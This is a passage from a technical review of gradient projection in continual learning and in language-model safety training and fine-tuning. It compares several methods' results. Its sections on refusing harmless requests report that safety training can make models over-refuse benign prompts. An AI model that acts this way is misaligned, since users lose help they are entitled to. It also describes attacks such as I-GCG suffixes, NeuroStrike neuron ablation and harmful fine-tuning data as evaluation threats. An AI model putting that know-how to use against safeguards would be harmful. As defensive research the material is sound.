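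### Separating Adam's two averages

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, studied how partial projection interacts with Adam's denominator, √v. If projection removes a share α of the gradient along a protected direction, √v eventually shrinks by the same share, so the effective learning rate in that direction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). Hu and colleagues measured factors of 2.14 at α = 0.5 and 5.38 at α = 0.8, close to the predicted 2 and 5.

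Their main experiments trained a language model with 256 million weights on eight kinds of text in sequence, including Wikipedia, news, books and medical abstracts. They measured forgetting as how much the model's result on each kind of text worsened from its best to the end of training, averaged over all the kinds. In the clean test, where gradients from successive kinds of text overlapped little, they varied which gradient went into each of Adam's averages.

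| Gradient in the numerator | Gradient in the denominator | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 12.6 |
| Raw | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected | 11.0 |
| Projected | Raw | 9.1 |

Using the raw gradient in the denominator cut forgetting from 11.0 to 9.1, because the denominator no longer shrinks when projection shrinks the numerator. In the one-weight example, the step becomes 0.1/0.2, half its former size, which is the reduction projection was meant to produce. To test this explanation, Hu and colleagues kept the projected gradient in both averages but enlarged the denominator until the effective learning rate roughly matched that of the raw-gradient version. Forgetting fell to 9.4, most of the same improvement.

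Some of the paper's other results fit the explanation less well. Its change also reduced forgetting from 11.8 to 10.9 with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no denominator, so something else must account for that gain. The paper also reports two values for the arrangement with a raw numerator and a projected denominator, 12.1 in the table above and 13.4 in a separate comparison. The explanation predicts more forgetting than the 12.6 of unprotected training, so only the second value fits.

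The harder test used successive texts whose gradients overlapped strongly.

| Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| No protection | 13.2 |
| FOPNG | 12.8 |
| Adam-NSCL | 12.5 |
| 0.5% replay | 11.6 |
| Projected gradient in both averages, fixed strength | 12.6 |
| Projected gradient in both averages, adaptive strength | 10.8 |
| Raw gradient in the denominator, fixed strength | 14.1 |
| Raw gradient in the denominator, adaptive strength | 9.4 |

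The projection baselines gave almost no protection, and mixing in just 0.5% of old data worked better. The Adam-NSCL result needs some caution, because Hu and colleagues classify it as a method that feeds projected gradients into both of Adam's moving averages. The original version projects the update after Adam has computed it, so it avoids this failure.

Correcting the denominator alone made forgetting worse than no protection at all. The full repair, Adaptive-OGP, therefore also adjusts the projection strength α. It measures the overlap s, a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the protected subspace, and sets α = 0.5(1 − s), so protection weakens as overlap grows. It removes up to 40% of the component along each protected direction when s is 0.2, and up to 20% when s is 0.6.

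Overlapping texts can teach the model the same things as well as interfere with each other, which could explain this result. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues created overlap by mixing earlier text into the new text, which amounts to replay. When earlier text made up 80% of the mixture, forgetting without protection was only 6.9. Fixed-strength projection raised it to 13.1, while the full repair reached 6.4. Much of the benefit of the adaptive schedule may therefore come from no longer deleting updates that help the model on both texts.

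The hard test was also unusual. Its median overlap was 0.52, while only 2.6% of transitions in the ordinary text sequences exceeded 0.5. But the advantage persisted in more natural conditions. On a sequence of 16 kinds of text, forgetting was 14.7 for FOPNG, 12.8 for 0.5% replay and 10.2 for the full repair.

The same change to Adam also reduces forgetting with replay. In the clean test, forgetting with replay was 9.8 units when the mixed gradient went into both averages and 8.7 when only the new text's gradient went into the denominator, compared with 9.1 for projection with the same correction. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with low-rank adapters on a sequence of language tasks. Forgetting was 10.8 points with the repair, 13.2 with Adam-NSCL and 9.4 with 5% replay. Average accuracy was nearly the same for the repair (55.2%) and 5% replay (54.8%).

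Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula describes a single direction and is exact only when that direction coincides with one weight. They regard the shrinking denominator as only one cause of forgetting, and their repair needs a signal for when one task ends and the next begins. They did not test optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, or models above 7 billion weights. They also warn that the method can preserve unsafe behaviour from earlier training as effectively as useful knowledge. The repair corrects the size of the step but does not keep it perpendicular to the protected directions, because a raw denominator still divides different weights by different amounts.

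*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a similar separation for a different purpose. It adds a penalty that keeps the network able to learn, but calculates both of Adam's averages from the task gradient alone and applies the penalty as a separate step. If the penalty were included in those averages, it could change the scale of the task updates, and Adam could change the strength of the penalty.

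### PCGrad and Adam's memory

Projection can increase Adam's denominator as well as shrink it. PCGrad removes the opposing parts of two gradients before they can cancel, so the combined gradient can be longer than the plain sum, as in the worked example. This can increase v, the running average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator.

Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, measured this effect in small networks that compressed two signals into two numbers and reconstructed both. During ordinary training, conflict between the two tasks cancelled more than 90% of the accumulated squared gradients in the shared layers. PCGrad multiplied the final sum of v in those layers by 1.42 and reduced Adam's average scaling of updates to 71% of its former value.

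Takahashi then copied only the v from PCGrad training into a network trained without PCGrad, leaving its weights and its other average unchanged. After the copy, the training conditions switched to favour the signal that the network had been reconstructing less accurately. Over the next ten updates, the network's accuracy shifted towards that signal by 0.047 less than it did with its own v, on a scale from −1 to 1. A projection method can therefore slow later learning through Adam's v even after the projection has stopped. After 50 updates in this experiment, the effect was small and had changed sign.

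## Safety training that protects general abilities

In safety training, the protected objective is usually general ability, so projection removes part of the safety gradient. This could make the model less safe in ways that are easy to miss. Two recent methods use projection this way in language models. OGPSA (2026) protects gradients computed on a few hundred general examples, much as OGD does. NSPO (December 2025) protects the layer inputs that general tasks produce, as GPM does.

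### How OGPSA projects the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues introduced OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. It uses two reference sets of 200 examples each. One contains helpful answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model responses, and the other contains correct answers from HaluEval, a dataset about made-up facts. Training repeats four steps:

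1. Compute the gradients g₁ and g₂ of the losses on the helpfulness and truthfulness sets.
2. Use Gram-Schmidt to turn them into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1. If almost nothing of g₂ remains after this, OGPSA drops the second direction.
3. For the next K steps, remove the components along u₁ and u₂ from each safety gradient g, which leaves g̃.
4. Return to step 1, because the reference gradients change as the weights move.

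K is 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, OGPSA computes the directions about 8 times during three passes of SFT and 16 times during one pass of DPO.

Sun and colleagues prove that g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. Any permitted direction v of length 1 is perpendicular to u₁ and u₂, so ⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g̃, v⟩, which is largest when v points along g̃. Adam's rescaling and the delay between refreshes weaken this guarantee.

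OGPSA is an always-on method, so it also removes gradient components that would help. Suppose u₁ = (1, 0, 0), u₂ = (0, 1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−2, 1, 2). A step along this gradient would raise the helpfulness loss but lower the truthfulness loss. OGPSA keeps only (0, 0, 2), and the safety loss falls at a rate of 4 instead of 9. GEM's rule would give (0, 1, 2), which lowers the safety loss at a rate of 5 and also lowers the truthfulness loss. Sun and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to future work, so it is unclear how much of the safety gradient OGPSA removes in practice, or how much of the removed part would have done harm.

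### Taking the average gain apart

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers with safety labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the target answers, all of which were refusals. For DPO, the rejected answer was the dataset's most unsafe answer to the same request.

Four of the ten tests measure safety. XSTest, WildChat and Stereotype measure how often the model refuses harmful prompts, toxic conversations and stereotype-related questions, respectively. StrongReject measures how well the model resists two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer harmful requests. The six general tests are SimpleQA, MMLU, IFEval, GPQA (graduate-level science), HHH (choosing helpful, honest and harmless answers) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately misleading wording).

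The headline result is the average gain, the mean relative change in the ten scores since before safety training. After SFT followed by DPO, projection raises it from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. Each test contributes

(score with projection − score without projection) / (10 × score before safety training)

The table shows each test's contribution in percentage points.

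| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, without → with projection | Contribution | Llama, before | Llama, without → with projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 92.50 → 90.50 | −0.31 | 88.50 | 87.00 → 91.50 | +0.51 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 65.80 → 63.60 | −1.38 | 15.80 | 59.40 → 45.80 | −8.61 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 99.62 → 100.00 | +0.04 | 89.85 | 72.61 → 88.12 | +1.73 |
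| StrongReject | 44.83 | 95.53 → 97.14 | +0.36 | 56.59 | 99.87 → 94.48 | −0.95 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 → 3.03 | +7.51 | 1.90 | 0.28 → 3.28 | +15.79 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 → 31.31 | +0.10 | 22.90 | 26.94 → 27.95 | +0.44 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 → 70.64 | −0.20 | 71.07 | 69.00 → 70.00 | +0.14 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 → 63.96 | +1.87 | 67.28 | 43.25 → 57.67 | +2.14 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.36 → 88.98 | +0.07 | 86.61 | 84.53 → 84.98 | +0.05 |
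| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 66.92 → 72.35 | +0.70 | 46.30 | 34.51 → 43.73 | +1.99 |
| Total | | | +8.76 | | | +13.23 |

On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection adds to the average gain. Accuracy on SimpleQA rises by only 2.5 percentage points, but that is 75% of the 3.33% the model scored before safety training. Without SimpleQA, projection would raise the average gain by only 1.4 points on Qwen and would lower it by 2.8 points on Llama, from 31.4% to 28.6%.

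The Llama reversal depends on WildChat, where the low starting score of 15.80 also magnifies relative changes. Without both tests, projection adds 3.3 points on Qwen and 7.6 on Llama. A relative average is a poor summary when one or two low starting scores can decide the outcome.

Safety training lowered Qwen's mean raw score on the six general tests from 56.9 to 51.8 without projection, and to 55.0 with it. Llama's mean fell from 49.3 to 43.1 without projection, and to 47.9 with it. Projection therefore avoided roughly two thirds to three quarters of the loss, mostly on instruction-following and AdvGLUE. It hardly changed the mean of the four safety scores, which went from 88.4 to 87.8 on Qwen and from 79.7 to 80.0 on Llama. But on Llama, a large gain on stereotypes offset losses of 13.6 points on toxic conversations and 5.4 points on jailbreaks.

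### When projection makes the model safer

The effect on safety depends on the training method and the model. The table shows three of the safety scores that Sun and colleagues got with SFT or DPO alone.

| Model and training | StrongReject, without → with projection | WildChat, without → with projection | XSTest, without → with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 90.48 → 87.37 | 64.20 → 57.60 | 87.00 → 87.50 |
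| Qwen, DPO | 63.60 → 72.64 | 41.40 → 49.40 | 87.00 → 94.50 |
| Llama, SFT | 97.27 → 94.81 | 50.00 → 47.00 | 83.00 → 86.00 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.66 → 85.89 | 42.80 → 38.40 | 81.00 → 95.00 |

With DPO on Qwen, projection improved every safety score. This is unlikely to be pure chance, because Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights followed the same pattern. Projection raised their StrongReject scores by about 5 points with DPO and lowered them by 1 to 2 points with SFT. Llama was the exception, losing nearly 12 points with DPO.

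To first order, removing part of the safety gradient can only make the safety loss fall more slowly, so the theory does not predict these improvements. However, the DPO loss does not directly measure resistance to jailbreaks. Refusals also differ from unsafe answers in length and style, and part of the gradient may lower the loss by teaching the model those two differences. If projection removed that part, the remaining updates could improve refusals more. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

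The tests on Qwen included one stronger attack, I-GCG, which optimizes text added to a harmful request until the model complies. Its success rate was 82% before safety training. After SFT, the rate was 32% without projection and 26% with it. After DPO, it was 54% without projection and 24% with it. These results show no sign that projection creates a new weakness to I-GCG, but attackers who adapt to the defence or spread a request over several turns could still find a weakness.

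### Which reference data works

OGPSA can protect only what its reference gradients represent, so the choice of examples should matter. The table compares reference sets for SFT on Qwen.

| Reference data | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| Helpfulness | 91.60 | 1.16 | 58.04 |
| Truthfulness | 86.09 | 3.70 | 62.85 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 88.60 | 3.49 | 63.40 |
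| Both, as two directions | 87.43 | 3.61 | 63.03 |
| School mathematics problems | 91.23 | 3.44 | 60.63 |

The truthfulness set restored factual recall, as expected, but it also improved instruction-following more than the helpfulness set did. More surprisingly, 200 mathematics problems restored factual recall almost as well as the truthfulness set, without lowering the StrongReject score. The reference gradient therefore seems to protect abilities beyond the subject of its examples.

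The protected ability may be the willingness to answer at all. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on refusals alone, and the model's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34. The paper also reports that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. A knowledge score can therefore fall because the model declines to answer, even if it hasn't forgotten the facts. This would explain why mathematics problems protect factual recall, but not why the helpfulness set protects it so little.

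With SFT, using separate directions for helpfulness and truthfulness had no clear advantage over using one averaged direction. With DPO, separate directions gave an IFEval score of 63.40, compared with 61.00 for the averaged direction. That difference is hard to interpret, because the score varied with no consistent trend between 61.18 and 64.33 when Sun and colleagues used 50, 100, 150 or 200 examples per set. Their paper gives no error bars. SimpleQA scores varied less, from 3.24 to 3.37, so even 50 examples were enough to protect performance on it.

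### How often to refresh the directions

The refresh interval affected safety as well as general ability. The table gives results for DPO on Qwen.

| Projection | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Directions never refreshed | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Refresh every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
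| Refresh every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |

Computing the directions only once, at the start, did not protect factual recall. This fits the earlier finding that a gradient perpendicular to the protected one can conflict with it after a few steps. Refreshing the directions every 2 steps gave the best StrongReject and SimpleQA scores but the worst instruction-following, below that of unprotected training. With SFT, the choice between refreshing every 5, 15 or 30 steps made little difference to the SimpleQA score (3.56 to 3.68), but without any refresh the score was 1.02.

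### What OGPSA costs in time

Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed only about a tenth more text than plain SFT but took 61% longer, so most of the extra time probably went into storing and projecting gradients.

Mixing in general data restored the SimpleQA score to 3.47 on Qwen but reduced the StrongReject score from 90.48 to 70.38. OGPSA was clearly better than this mixture, but the comparison covered only one mixture. Mou and colleagues varied the amount of general data and found that more of it preserved ability better but reduced the safety gain. They also compared three general datasets. LIMA allowed the largest safety gain and caused the largest loss of ability, while OpenOrca had the smallest of both.

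Sun and colleagues also compared OGPSA with GPM. After SFT on Qwen, GPM raised the IFEval score from 57.30 to 61.92, close to OGPSA's 63.03. But GPM raised the SimpleQA score only from 0.79 to 1.06, while OGPSA raised it to 3.61.

### NSPO and the null space of general tasks

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the input-based approach to reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, prepares a projection for each linear layer before safety training begins:

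1. Feed 1,000 general examples from common-sense, mathematics and coding datasets into the original model, and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how much the inputs vary along each direction.
3. Treat every eigenvalue of 0.0005 or less as zero, and make the corresponding eigenvectors the columns of a matrix Û.

During training, NSPO computes the GRPO gradient for safety and multiplies it by ÛÛᵀ. The layer's outputs on the 1,000 examples should then stay almost the same, as with Adam-NSCL.

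The cutoff is a fixed number, unlike GPM's share of the total or Adam-NSCL's multiple of the smallest singular value. Each extra word adds to KKᵀ, which can raise its eigenvalues but never lower them. More text of the same kind can therefore push directions over the cutoff and leave fewer directions for safety training.

NSPO also removes the KL penalty, which standard GRPO uses to limit drift from a reference model. Niu and colleagues argue that this penalty works against safety because the reference is the less safe original model. Removing it also saves the time spent running that model. On Llama 3 8B, a training step took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, 108.5 with standard GRPO and 81.2 with GRPO without the penalty. Peak memory was 2 to 3 gigabytes higher with NSPO than with standard GRPO.

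### What NSPO's theorems guarantee

Niu and colleagues give three mathematical arguments for the method. In the first, they use the same null-space argument as for Adam-NSCL to conclude that NSPO does not degrade general capabilities. The limits described earlier also apply. Inputs outside the span of K have no protection, the cutoff makes the protection approximate, and Adam's rescaling can move the update out of the permitted directions.

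The second result is that projection never makes a gradient longer, which Niu and colleagues present as a guarantee of stable training. This rules out one source of instability, but an optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradient, so the gradient's length is a poor guide to the length of the step.

The third states that the projected gradient is a valid descent direction for the safety objective. Write A for the original gradient of a layer and P for the projection ÛÛᵀ. Then

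⟨A, AP⟩ = ‖AÛ‖² ≥ 0

so there is some learning rate at which the step does not raise the safety loss. This holds even when AÛ is zero and the model learns nothing. It also says nothing about how much slower learning becomes, or whether the learning rate used in training is small enough. The loss itself depends on rewards from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, so the theorem can't guarantee safer answers where that classifier is wrong.

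### Results with NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, 40% of the dataset. The table shows nine of their 14 tests. The first four measure attack success, where lower is better, and the rest measure general ability.

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, NSPO | Qwen, before | Qwen, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
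| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

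NSPO improved both models' results on all seven safety tests, with almost no loss of measured ability on Qwen. On Llama, the largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. Other methods came close to NSPO on either safety or general ability, but not both. W-DOOR, which trains on refusals while making harmful answers less likely, matched NSPO on HarmBench with Qwen, but its MATH score was only 37.15. BFPO, which trains on both safety and helpfulness preferences, kept Qwen's abilities intact but left HarmBench attack success at 11.33%.

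An ablation separates the effect of projection from that of removing the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but considerably less capable. Standard GRPO preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain, while NSPO did well on both. This is good evidence that the projection itself protects general ability, but weaker evidence that projection beats a well-chosen penalty, because the comparison uses only one penalty strength. The paper also gives two values for that strength, 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in its list of settings.

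### How much the projection matrix matters

Niu and colleagues conclude that a mixture of general data preserves ability best, that a larger sample preserves more ability but makes the model less safe, and that a moderate cutoff gives the best balance between ability and safety. The detailed scores for Qwen give little support for these conclusions. The average score on the seven general tests was 59.34 with the mixed data, 59.33 with either common-sense or mathematics data, and 59.17 with code. Protecting code inputs did not give the best programming score, and protecting mathematics inputs did not give the best GSM8K score.

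Sample size had no consistent effect on ability or safety either. With 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 examples, average ability was 58.8, 59.3, 59.4 and 59.2, and average attack success was 4.1%, 4.9%, 4.8% and 4.5%. Lowering the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0005, which protects more directions, raised average ability from 59.1 to 59.3 and average attack success from 4.2% to 4.7%. This is the expected trade-off, but the differences are tiny for a hundredfold change in the cutoff. Runs with nearly the same settings had SORRY-Bench rates ranging from 19.5% to 23.9% across tables, so noise could explain most of these effects.

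NSPO's results therefore seem to depend little on its reference data, while OGPSA's depend heavily on theirs. One possible reason is that the main input directions in a language model are similar for most kinds of text. Another is that the seven general tests leave out the most vulnerable abilities. None measures factual recall as SimpleQA does, and GPM failed to protect factual recall in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

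### Refusing harmless requests

Neither method's main tests check whether the trained model refuses too much. XSTest's designers wanted to detect exaggerated caution, so they included harmless prompts that look suspicious as well as harmful ones. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful prompts and counted every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) introduces a competing method and tests NSPO as a baseline. It also measures the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a model fully answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO reduced average attack success from 31.52% to 8.15%, while average ability barely changed, from 43.79 to 43.58. But the share of harmless prompts fully answered fell from 94.4% to 84.8%, and it fell by 8 to 9 points on a smaller Llama model and a larger Qwen model. Preserving a model's outputs on mathematics, code and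 common-sense questions evidently does not preserve how it handles borderline requests.

The same comparison includes GRPO without projection, using a reward based on a written safety policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO was slightly safer than NSPO, with a 7.50% attack success rate. It matched NSPO on general ability (43.62) but refused harmless prompts somewhat more often, answering 82.0% of them. The two methods use different rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of projection, but it shows that reinforcement learning can preserve general ability without projection.

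### Low-rank safety training without projection

Restricting safety training to low-rank adapters may also avoid much of the loss. Mou and colleagues trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, without general data or projection. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 40.05% to 7.80%, while MMLU fell only from 70.43 to 69.47 and MATH-500 from 71.2 to 70.2. Llama 3.1 8B also lost less than 2% on each general test, but Mistral 7B lost about 5 to 6% on knowledge and open-ended conversation. Mou and colleagues say the losses were small because the adapters' changes were largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, although the training did not enforce this.

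Sun and colleagues found low-rank adapters much less effective at preserving ability on the same Qwen model. After SFT, MMLU fell only from 73.50 to 71.50, which is close to Mou and colleagues' result, but IFEval fell from 64.33 to 51.39 and SimpleQA from 3.33 to 0.67. Mou and colleagues did not use IFEval or SimpleQA, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, although the training data also differed.

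Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, offer a possible reason why instruction-following suffers more. Adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, made three reasoning models about as safe as full training did and kept most of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. The approach worked less well when the ability to preserve was instruction-following. In a simplified linear model, they show that an adapter with more rank than safety needs damages the original ability roughly in proportion to

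excess rank / number of dimensions the original ability uses

If reasoning uses many dimensions and instruction-following uses few, the same adapter damages instruction-following more. Projection would then help most where safety training threatens abilities that use few dimensions, and OGPSA's IFEval results are consistent with that.

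## Fine-tuning that protects safety behaviour

OGPSA and NSPO project the safety gradient, so the model loses some of what it would have learned about safety. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, safety is the protected objective instead, and projection limits how well the model learns the customer's task. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) defines the problem as finding the weight change that most improves the task, subject to preserving safe behaviour on harmful prompts. Some methods project each gradient during training, and others project the whole weight change afterwards.

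### How SafeGrad projects the task gradient

Yi and colleagues, who measured the cosines between task and safety gradients, built a method called SafeGrad on that finding. It assumes that the company holds a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers, and that the customer's data may contain harmful examples. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the task gradient b on the customer's data and the alignment gradient a on the trusted set.
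2. If ⟨a, b⟩ is negative, replace b with b̃, using the same formula as A-GEM. Otherwise keep b.
3. Move the weights against b̃ + ρa, where ρ is normally 1.

Unlike A-GEM, the third part trains on the alignment objective at every step. The alignment loss measures how far the predictions of the model in training are from the original model's, using the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. This loss covers every possible next word, whereas ordinary training on refusals raises the probability of one target answer. As with EOUPCT, the loss's gradient is zero until the model begins to drift, so SafeGrad at first has no alignment gradient to project against.

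In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews to classify, and between 5% and 25% were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts for which Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged the model's answer as unsafe. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data. PTST omits the safety instructions from the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when the model is in use.

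| Share of harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Harmful score, SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Harmful score, PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| Harmful score, SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Task accuracy, plain fine-tuning | 94.38 | 94.15 | 94.50 | 94.38 | 94.04 |
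| Task accuracy, SafeGrad | 93.69 | 93.58 | 93.92 | 93.46 | 93.92 |

As the share of harmful data grows, SafeGrad's harmful score barely rises, while the other defences weaken steadily. SafeGrad loses an average of 0.58 points of accuracy, or about five of the 872 reviews in the test set. A small loss is expected from the cosines between the gradients, which averaged −0.05 at 25% harmful data. That corresponds to removing 0.25% of the gradient's energy.

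Classifying film reviews is easy, so there was little accuracy to lose. SafeGrad lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on news classification, but accuracy on school mathematics rose from 60.0% to 66.2%. The alignment term may have helped in mathematics by keeping the model close to the original, which could already have been better at the subject than the fine-tuned version.

### How much of the protection comes from projection

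The small cosine also makes it unclear how much projection contributes. If the two gradients were equally long, with a cosine of −0.05, plain addition would still lower the alignment loss 95% as fast as the alignment gradient alone. The task gradient would have to be 20 times as long to cancel the alignment gradient's effect. That is plausible early in training, when the alignment gradient is still close to zero, but the cosines alone are not enough to confirm it.

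The SafeGrad ablations vary the alignment loss, its weight and the number of trusted examples, but none removes the projection while keeping the alignment term. The closest comparison is with SafeInstr, which scored 32.7 with 20% harmful data, against 11.7 for a version of SafeGrad that trains on refusals instead of using the KL loss. Part of that gap may come from the extra weight SafeGrad gives the trusted examples, which get their own batch at every step. In SafeInstr, the 100 trusted examples make up about a tenth of the mixed data.

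The choice of alignment loss affects both safety and memory use. With only ten trusted examples, the harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with refusals. However, the KL loss needs predictions from the original model. Plain fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours of graphics memory, compared with 14.4 for SafeGrad with refusals and 27.7 for SafeGrad with the KL loss.

SafeGrad's film-review test may overstate the harm from plain fine-tuning, because it teaches short answers and scores them with Llama Guard 3. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers. Some models then answered safety questions with single characters too, and Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Such misclassification would not easily explain why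 the harmful scores of SafeInstr and PTST climb as the share of harmful data grows.

### Choosing at random which gradient to correct

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence against attacks that come after fine-tuning, including jailbreaks and NeuroStrike, which switches off the neurons most responsible for refusals. The method does not give safety permanent priority. Its safety loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and with the most safety-relevant 5% of neurons in each layer set to zero, so that refusals do not depend on a few neurons. A further term keeps the model's predictions similar in the two conditions.

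When the safety gradient conflicts with the task gradient, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, projects it against the other and adds the two. Gao and colleagues say that the random choice avoids systematically favouring either objective, and that correcting only one gradient avoids shrinking the update unnecessarily.

The balance holds only on average. If a is the safety gradient and b is the task gradient in the worked PCGrad example, correcting the task gradient lowers the safety loss but raises the task loss. Correcting the safety gradient gives an update of (5, 0), which lowers the safety loss at a rate of 15 and the task loss at a rate of 5. The second reason does not apply in this example either, because correcting both gradients gives the longest update of the three, but it does apply when the conflict is strong.

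The table compares three ways of combining the gradients in Llama 3.1 8B. Without any defence, accuracy on film reviews was 93% and NeuroStrike succeeded 89% of the time.

| Combination | Task accuracy | NeuroStrike success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 59% | 80% |
| Both gradients projected | 66% | 22% |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 92% | 4% |

These differences are hard to explain. In the same notation, NeuronGuard's update in a conflict, averaged over the random choice, is

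½(a + b̃) + ½(ã + b) = ½(a + b) + ½(ã + b̃)

which is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the update with both gradients projected. First-order reasoning would therefore place its accuracy somewhere between 59% and 66%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Gao and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds. The randomness may help in some other way, perhaps through the optimizer, but the paper does not test this. An accuracy of 59% is also strikingly low for a two-way choice on which SafeInstr lost almost nothing.

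The full method reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 65% to 62% on Llama and from 65% to 58% on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Projecting the finished update

An earlier approach, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), edits the weights after fine-tuning and leaves the training itself unchanged. It uses the published base model, which only predicts text, and the published aligned model, which has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each layer, it subtracts one model's weights from the other's to get a matrix V. After a customer has trained an adapter on the aligned model, Safe LoRA projects the adapter's weight change onto the directions in V's columns. If the cosine between the original change and its projection is below a threshold, Safe LoRA keeps only the projection.

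The method needs no safety data or further training. Hsu and colleagues found a good balance between safety and usefulness by projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies in the protected directions and deletes the rest, which is the opposite of what null-space methods do. It assumes that changes along the alignment directions are safe. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so the exact projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues propose a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which scales each direction in proportion to its squared singular value and so gives the most weight to the directions that alignment changed most.

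Deleting everything outside the subspace may remove much of what the model learned from the customer's training. *CSULoRA* (2026) therefore keeps the part inside the subspace and only shrinks the rest, by an amount that depends on its relative energy.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

All of these subspace methods assume that safety occupies directions that ordinary learning doesn't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They applied an SVD to the weight change between each base model and its aligned version, and took the top directions as the candidate safety subspace.

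They then fine-tuned all the weights of the aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. After training, they projected the weight change to either remove the part in the top alignment directions or keep only that part. One control used random directions from the same SVD, and another used directions from a random matrix. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

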